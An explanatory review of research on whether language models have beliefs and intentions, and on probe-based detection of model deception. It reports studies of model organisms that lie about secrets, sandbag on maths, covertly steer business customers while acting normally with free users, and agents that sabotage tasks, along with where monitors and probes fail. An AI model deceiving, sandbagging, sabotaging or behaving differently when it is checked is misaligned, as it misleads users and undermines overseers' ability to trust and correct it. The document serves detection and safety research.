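A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the heating depends on it, but hardly anyone would say the thermostat believes the room is cold. Similarly, a direction in a language model's activations can separate true statements from false ones and affect the model's answers without being a belief. Philosophers have proposed further conditions for belief, and researchers can test most of them with probes and interventions.

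### The possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts with something weaker than belief. Suppose BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The explanation assumes that some part of BERT represents parts of speech. Harding sets three conditions for a set of activations to represent a property:

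1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe that succeeds on held-out examples is enough to establish the first condition. For use, Harding asks for a demanding kind of ablation. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so the ablation has to make every plausible stand-in for them less certain. If $g(h)$ is the set of probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible labels, and $a$ is the change to the activation, this means

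$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

for every such probe $g$. In a later version of the paper, Harding suggests considering only accurate linear probes that are no larger than they need to be. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information.

Misrepresenting a property differs from not representing it at all. BERT misrepresents "waltzes" if its activations generally carry information about parts of speech, but the activation for this sentence leads later layers to treat the noun as a verb. To test this, a researcher edits the activation so that the readings of all the plausible probes move towards "noun", then checks whether BERT accepts the sentence.

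The same test applies to false statements. Suppose a model answers "true" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If a probe also classifies the statement as true, and correcting the internal state it reads makes the model answer "false", then the model had represented the statement incorrectly. If the probe already classifies the statement as false, the wrong answer has another cause, and the model may be lying or playing a role.

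*Representation in large language models* disputes the third condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error.

The 2025 paper also objects to defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does. That may be right for a general theory, but both features are useful for truth probes. An overseer most needs to recognise when a model is wrong or dishonest. The task matters because a model ordered to answer incorrectly, like the one Tiwari and colleagues studied, uses the truth correctly for its task when it gives a false answer.

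The condition also limits what "information" can mean. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in this sense can never be wrong, but the statistical information that probes measure allows for errors.

Harding writes about parts of a system and does not offer the conditions as a complete definition, even of representation. Belief must require more than these three conditions, because the thermostat's strip arguably satisfies them all. Direct sunlight, for example, can make the strip misrepresent the room's temperature.

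### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The last column of the table applies them to the truth probes from earlier sections.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence from truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the facts | Strong for simple, settled facts |
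| Coherence | Readings fit together across "not", "and", "or" and paraphrases | Poor for probes trained only on affirmative statements, much better for Bürger and colleagues' general direction |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across subjects | Good transfer between some topics, but sums become readable at later layers than facts about cities |
| Use | The model uses the readings as beliefs when it decides what to output | Removing a truth direction flipped 18 per cent of answers in one task |

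Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a developer could train a model on false text, but reasonableness is much harder to test. To test accuracy, researchers have to use settled facts, which most Westerners also believe and anyone can easily check online.

Coherence does not require knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. If $p$ is the probability of truth that a probe assigns to a statement, coherence requires

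$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1, \qquad p(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\big(p(A),\, p(B)\big)$$

A probe that gives 0.9 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fails badly as a measure of belief, because the two scores are inconsistent. A thermostat's state is even further from being a belief, because the thermostat cannot combine its reading with others.

Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could have beliefs in some sense even if it tracked the truth about cities and the truth about numbers in unrelated ways, though it would have no single representation of belief. The method as a whole could still count as uniform if researchers could predict which layer to read for each kind of statement.

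Use is the hardest standard to test. In a hypothetical example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper. This would be better evidence of belief than if the model only changed its answer from "True" to "False", because the shift also affects its practical advice. But the effect of a belief depends on what else drives the model. A dishonest model can use a true belief to deceive people, while an honest one would use it to inform them, so researchers can't identify beliefs by looking for one particular change in output.

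### A character with false views

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

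The researchers scaled the truth-probe readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also wrote a false claim into the model's reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

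| Training | Shift in reading towards "true" | Defended the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Deeper character training starts from a written description of the character's outlook and adds practice in self-description. Emergent misalignment is a broad change for the worse after training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice. The emergent misalignment row is not strictly comparable with the others because the claims were different. Its shift covers falsehoods about historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

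When asked who it was, the model trained on answers in character gave the character's identity 98 per cent of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false claims under mild pressure. It defended claims that are true today, and that the character would also have accepted, 65 per cent of the time. The probe's readings and the model's behaviour both suggest that it was playing a part. Prompting a model to play the character also had little effect on the probe's readings.

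After deeper character training, the evidence conflicts. The model defended most of the false claims and reasoned from them, as it would if it believed them, but the probe reading moved only an eighth of the way from "false" to "true". The model may believe the claims without the probe detecting it, or it may be playing a role more consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards do not settle the matter, because the state that meets the accuracy standard is apparently not the one that guides the answers.

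The probe may measure something besides truth. After training on answers in character, the falsehoods the characters accepted scored 0.43 on the scale. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.4, much closer to "true" than an ordinary falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track how plausible or likely a statement is. They can rule out that the probe simply tracks what the character would say, because the direction separating accepted from rejected falsehoods was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

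In Ghosh's experiment with a scholar in 1500, a prompt alone moved the readings towards "true". The position of the probe may explain why this result differs from that of Sturgeon and colleagues. Ghosh's strongest correlations came from the position where the model answers, which has to carry information about the coming answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of a statement supplied by the user.

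### What the reader believes

Representing what people believe would help a model predict or advise them. Such a representation would be accurate on textbook facts, because most readers believe them. It would also work across subjects and affect the model's output. It could therefore come close to meeting all four standards without being the model's own belief.

Checking for coherence can sometimes reveal that a probe tracks majority opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of people believe $A$, 60 per cent believe $B$, and the two beliefs are independent, so only 36 per cent believe both. Such a probe would accept $A$ and accept $B$ but reject "$A$ and $B$", which no coherent believer would do. This inconsistency doesn't show up on facts that nearly everyone accepts, such as those in most truth-probe datasets.

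A more direct test would include cases where the two beliefs disagree. Suppose a prompt contains a calendar that puts a meeting on either Tuesday or Thursday, and also says which of those days Anna thinks it is on. This gives four combinations. In all four, a probe for the model's own belief should match the calendar, and a probe for Anna's belief should match the day she thinks it is. Intervening to change the model's own belief should also change its answer to "When is the meeting?" but not to "When does Anna think it is?"

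A sycophantic model complicates this test. If Anna asks when the meeting is, the model may give the time she already believes is right, so its representation of her belief controls the answer as its own belief normally would. The researcher would need to have someone else ask, who doesn't care whether the answer agrees with Anna.

### A lie on the page

When a model reads a novel in which someone lies, its activations will probably represent lying, perhaps accurately. A probe that detects this representation has detected the character's lie rather than a lie by the model. The problem is worse when the model reads its own earlier replies, because a probe could detect that the text looks like a lie without detecting anything about how the model came to write it.

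*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false. It infers the belief from what the model says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave the same reply, "I do not know the answer.", in 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play distinguished the lies from the honest denials no better than random directions could. They mainly tracked the wording of the reply.

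The researchers then built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. However, the researchers had written the denials used to build it, so the model had not decided to lie in any of them. At most, the direction tracks whether the model knows the answer, which is one part of lying. It may also reflect other differences between the two sets of questions, since a text classifier could tell them apart 95 per cent of the time.

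Their other control uses models fine-tuned to lie, including one that knows the user's gender and denies knowing it. The original model reads the same transcripts. A detector that picks out the lies equally well in both models is responding to the text, while one that works only in the fine-tuned model is responding to something in that model's own state. For the model that denies knowing the user's gender, the direction for knowledge scored a few hundredths above the range of random directions on the Llama version and failed on the Mistral version.

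### A state now and a tendency later

Glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency that shows itself only in certain situations, and a tendency to lie is similar. If $C$ is a range of situations, including ones the model has never met, one measure of the tendency is the average probability of lying across them:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(\text{lie} \mid c)\big]$$

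A probe gives a score $s(h_{c_0})$ in one situation $c_0$. To infer $D$ from this score, a researcher has to show that such scores correlate with lying and that the correlation holds in the rest of $C$.

A model can be disposed to lie even if a probe gives it a low score in every test. One of the fine-tuned models that Al Zami and colleagues examined answers falsely when a trigger appears in the text. Without the trigger, the model may process the text just as it would when answering honestly, so the probe would have no lie to detect. The disposition is in the weights, which determine what the model would do if the trigger appeared.

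A single probe reading can be a poor predictor of a model's tendency, even one closely related to the property being read. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, models defended about 7 per cent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in whether a model defended a claim.

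Predicting behaviour in new kinds of situation gives better evidence of a disposition. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this without reading activations. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and thirteen decisions.

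They then tried to explain all sixteen responses with one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The chance of a "yes" in decision $j$ was

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some responses ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

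The predictions also carried over to new framings of the question. Three framings imply the same decision: an instruction to say yes above a probability of one third, a bet that wins two points or loses one, and a rule that penalises a missed case twice as much as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of these and predicted responses to the third. They also predicted responses in a subject area left out of the fitting. Predictions stayed accurate for the best models and became much worse for weaker ones. This is good evidence of a stable tendency in single decisions, but it does not cover long tasks in which a model acts many times.

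A belief may also be more a property of one conversation than of the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. The piece of reasoning that preceded an answer explained about half of the variation in the answers. A probe reading taken after one line of reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would believe after another. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's readings must be over time to count as beliefs.

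### What evidence of an intention would look like

An intention concerns something the model has not yet done. An observer who sees a model choose the left of two paths cannot tell whether it compared both, followed a simple rule or repeated a stored response. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that each need their own evidence: that activations contain information about possible futures, that the model actively constructs or compares those futures, and that the result guides its choice. Even then, the model might be predicting or simulating an outcome without intending it.

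To support the claim about content, Sion requires a study to define the future event precisely, take the measurement before the output, and show that the reading changes when the researcher changes the alternatives. The study must also rule out the possibility that the probe computed the answer from the prompt or the choice, and show that the probe can detect things known to be present. Evidence about processing would come from changing how much search a task demands and measuring what changes inside the network. To show that the represented future guides the choice, researchers must alter that representation and find that the choice changes as predicted.

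Sion's own experiments show how easily the claim about content can go wrong. Gemma-4-31B-it chose between two paths through a small network of labelled states. Just before the answer, a probe had to identify a state on the path the model was about to reject. The probe was right on both members of only 2 per cent of 293 matched pairs, compared with 19.5 per cent for a simple predictor that used features of the text and the model's choice. But further checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about the model.

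A better probe got up to about 69 per cent of pairs right, but a control reached 82 per cent by elimination. Only two states were possible at that point, so identifying the one on the chosen path also identified the other.

Sion therefore designed pairs of networks that had the same choice and the same activations for the candidate labels, but differed in which state on the rejected path led to a reward. A decoder that uses only the choice and those activations must give the same answer for both networks, so it can be right only half the time. The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which is compatible with guessing. It identified a state on the chosen path among twelve candidates with 89 per cent accuracy, which makes the null result on the rejected path more informative, but a different probe might still find the information. Sion did not test whether any representation of the rewarded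 state guides the choice.

Showing that a model intends to deceive would take more than a probe reading of "false". The activations before the reply would have to represent the user coming to believe the falsehood. To test this, a researcher could compare prompts in which the same false sentence would mislead the user with prompts in which the user already knows that it is false. Removing the representation should make the deception less likely. If the researcher instead prevents the model from stating the falsehood, a model that intends to deceive should try another way, such as the misleading but true statements that Berger studied.

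### Whether prediction is enough

A deflationist would say that most of this is unnecessary because, if a number predicts what a model will do, calling it a belief makes no practical difference. Smolin and Wilder's method shows how much this approach can achieve by turning a philosophical dispute into a test that weaker models can fail and that doesn't require white-box access. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the available responses together. This result also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that model behaviour offers too little evidence of stable beliefs, at least for capable models making decisions of this kind.

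Smolin and Wilder leave open what belief really is, so they do not go as far as the deflationist. They note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The deflationary view has a problem when a model is consistently dishonest. Suppose a model has learned to understate the risk of kidney disease, and does so in all sixteen responses. One hidden number would predict its behaviour very well, but that number would be the understated risk. A deflationist can reply that the lie will show up as a difference between what the model says under pressure and what it says when nothing is at stake, which is how Al Zami and colleagues define a model's belief. That reply works if researchers can find a situation in which the model has no reason to lie. If the model lies in every situation they can construct, its behaviour contains no such difference, and any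 evidence of what it believes has to come from inside the model.

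## How well internal readings predict deception and cheating

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether probes can detect deception in models that hide insider trading, sabotage a user's work or deny goals they acquired in training. In most of these tests, the probe reads the model's activations during the deception or shortly afterwards, so the results are weaker evidence about whether probes can predict what a model will do.

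### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, used two training sets. In the first, which follows Zou and colleagues, the model processes the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't rely on whether the finished sentence is true. The second consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

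*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes tests of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more elaborate situations. In one, the model plays a trading bot that trades on an inside tip and then has to report to its manager. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. The probe also gave far lower scores to chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect deception as a topic.

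Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the catch rates only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the average score of each response. Fixing this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play test from 96 to 73 per cent but left AUROC unchanged.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also tested probes in a social game in which some players have to deceive the others. Probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest consistently exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 at detecting lies told in the game.

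### Different lies, different directions

Probes of this kind did much worse when researchers tested them on a wider range of lies. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers six scenarios and includes both models told to lie and models trained to lie. In many of these scenarios, the probes' balanced accuracy was close to chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

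Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe on the smaller Gemma 2 9B, using ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game where the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, on a set of lies about known facts told under pressure.

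They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, while the layer and the statements each explained less than 3 per cent. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set from a list based on types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797.

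That last figure is too high, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test set. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe suited to it. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that this can work when the kind is known in advance. An overseer who doesn't know which kind to expect can expect a score of about 0.721.

The activations did contain the information. Probes trained on examples from the same test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets. Such probes can exploit any confound in the set, but Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a more specific reason for the failures. A probe they trained on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.706 on the trading bot's reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

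Next, they broke the role-play activations down into the 100 directions along which they varied most, and used labelled examples from the new setting to search for a handful to keep. A probe restricted to those directions, with its weights still fitted only to role-play, reached 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that also worked in the new settings, but a probe fitted to the full activations mixed it with features specific to role-play. Without examples from the new setting, it is hard to know which directions to keep. When a language model chose them from descriptions alone, the probe reached 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

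### Who decides what counts as deception

All these scores depend on correctly labelled responses. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers have no trustworthy examples of the kind of deception that matters most, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

Some deception doesn't depend on what the deceiver expects its audience to believe. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would stop if the bluff were obviously not working. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. Researchers can't tell these kinds of deception apart from one false answer, so they need to vary what the audience believes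 and check whether the model's answers change.

Role-play causes a second difficulty. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture before falsely reassuring the President. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, though it reads like fiction written at the prompt's request. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts most probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

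A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after the benchmark's role-play prompts, a single request to stop role-playing almost always got the model to drop the role. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

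Beliefs and desires jointly explain actions, so inferring one from an action requires an assumption about the other. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and so work out what it believes from what it does. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, which makes this inference harder. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no actions that could contradict its words.

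Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could rely on the model's written reasoning, but they would then label as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down. Deception may also have no common internal mark. Similarly, a chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it, because the program chooses each move by a general search. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* also argues that researchers first need to work out how descriptions such as "deceptive" relate to a model's mechanisms.

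Nobody can yet demonstrate that probes work on strategic deception. This doesn't prove that they fail, but it is nearly as serious for anyone who would have to act on a reading. There is good evidence that reliable labels are hard to produce in practice. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gathered about 200,000 responses and labelled many of them by whether an answer changed under pressure. When they gave a language model all the background information and asked it to check the labels, about a quarter changed.

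### Models with verified beliefs

Researchers know what they trained a model organism to do, but a model trained to deny a secret may have learned only to produce the denial. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

For three of the families, the creators had checked only behaviour. One team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Another team trained a model to believe that its user was female, but it still assumed a male user in 23 per cent of new situations.

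Another problem was that many of the organisms were built from Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely confessed to hidden traits on 17.5 to 20 per cent of relevant questions even without any such training. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. A detector could therefore score poorly on these organisms because it had failed or because there was no lie to detect. It could also score well by picking up some other trace of the training.

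In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues published tests on 13 model organisms, which they made by training seven hidden behaviours into Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B and dropping one combination that didn't lie consistently. One organism invents academic citations on AI safety, another underperforms at maths when the question is in English, and two "know" the user's gender but deny it. The researchers described each behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned on the edited text with the prompt removed.

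To verify the beliefs, they kept only lies in which the written reasoning showed the belief, and they gave some of the organisms new tasks that indirectly required it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief in 78 per cent of such tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60 per cent. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new maths questions.

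A test of prompted lying used 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

They compared four detectors:

- The instruction probe is a rebuilt version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe.
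- The "Did you lie?" probe asks the model that question after its answer and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole conversation including the written reasoning.

All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The three detectors other than the judge did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians, and its prompted results come from the corresponding base models.

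| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe retained the most signal when measured by balanced accuracy, but it only matched the instruction probe on AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Part of the instruction probe's collapse in balanced accuracy therefore came from its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and no longer suited the new data.

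To find out whether fine-tuning or the type of lie had lowered the probes' scores on the gender organisms, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the prompt used to create them. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on this prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the trained one. The instruction probe reached only 0.68 on the prompted version, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The comparison covers one type of secret in one base model.

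The judge's balanced accuracy on the organisms was 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires detecting the lie. A verified test set therefore leaves out lies that no existing method can detect.

### Sabotage and hidden goals

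*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI, reports far better results, including on seven of these organisms. The team trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which it defined as statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. The training set contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, an earlier part of the conversation or a well-known fact shows whether the last reply is false. In a typical example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The team trained simple probes on single layers and two larger kinds that combine many layers and tokens.

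The main test was sabotage by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an agent works on an ordinary task with software tools, and in some runs it also has instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored both possible answers. If $s$ is the probe's falsehood score for an answer, the reading is

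$$c = s(\text{No}) - s(\text{Yes})$$

The difference between the two scores is high when the denial looks false and the admission looks true. As with matched pairs, anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. The probe tests whether a denial of sabotage would be false, rather than detecting sabotage directly.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agent's actions. The difference was larger at strict thresholds. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the large model Kimi K3. In SHADE-Arena, probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set. Probes did much worse on the smallest models.

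The probes had one advantage over the text monitors, which did not get the agent's system prompt or its reasoning. The agent's activations depend on its whole context, including the instruction to pursue the side task. The probes can't have succeeded just by detecting that instruction, because it was also present in the steps before the sabotage began, which counted as innocent. But an agent that developed the same aim by itself would have no such instruction in its context, and might be harder to monitor with probes.

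The tests on model organisms are more informative. In one test, two organisms gave the same denial of the same goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the text did not show which denials were lies. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one new, AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that sandbagged on maths.

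The FAR.AI team argues that the model that sandbags on maths may not believe it has the goal when asked about it directly, and notes that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the data, which included only denials that a monitor had flagged as lies based on the model's reasoning. If a low score always counts as evidence that the model lacked the belief, no result could show that the probe had missed a lie.

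A simpler method did about as well on the eight organisms. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the large probes. The probabilities helped identify lies even though the organisms' answers were dishonest. The probes' advantage was clearer on the agent tests, where they beat this method at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

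The new organism steers paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2 per cent of the denials when free users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no such goal. An auditor who asked only as a free user would have learned almost nothing about how the model treats business customers.

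A model can cheat without saying anything false. In reward hacking, it exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Telling FIBS* cites two studies from 2026 that apply internal readings to this behaviour, one by Taufeeque and colleagues in coding environments and one by Bergen and colleagues during evaluations. Labels are easier to get for reward hacking because researchers can often see from the code whether the model cheated, though they can't tell from the code alone whether it knew it was cheating.

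### Why the results differ

A detector trained on models told to lie may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered yes-or-no questions both as themselves and in character, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Smith and colleagues would question calling such answers lies, but this definition makes the study a clear test for falsehood.

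At first, every false answer followed a prompt to play a character and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character prompt. In a further test, the true answers disobeyed an instruction and the false ones obeyed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replied either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

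| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

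In the training data for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe (first row), a true statement that comes after an instruction to deceive counts as deceptive and also disobeys the instruction, so the probe could have learned either property. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because the probe in the fourth row almost always selected the obedient answer and still did well on the characters. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two others for confounds, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

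The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included prompts that demanded the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. But that test used one-sentence answers about settled facts, so it doesn't show that the probe would recognise sabotage.

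Another possible reason detectors fail is that researchers train them on words the model didn't choose. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies in 12 settings. On kinds of lie included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning it, so training on a model's own lies is apparently not enough. It apparently isn't necessary either, because the FAR.AI probes learned almost entirely from text that the models under study had not written and still worked on what those models did as agents.

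The breadth and size of the FAR.AI training set may explain part of the difference, though Hopkins and colleagues found that mixing more kinds of lie did not help. Hopkins and colleagues also trained their detectors to answer a question about the model's own conduct, and a model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, the model chose an answer marked with a star, then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. That reason may have been an invented explanation rather than a lie, in which case the label was wrong. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, monitors could predict from activations whether a hint had changed an answer, so a hint's influence can be detectable in activations whether or not the model can report it.

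Clues in the text can make a detector look better than it is. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging from numerical summaries of text. Their detector caught 89 per cent of cases when the data mixed several models, but 2 per cent when all the text came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing. FAR.AI's test with identical denials rules out clues in the wording, but it compares two differently trained models. The Bird Labs organism helps check whether differences between models explain a probe's readings, because the readings there changed with the type of customer while the weights stayed the same.

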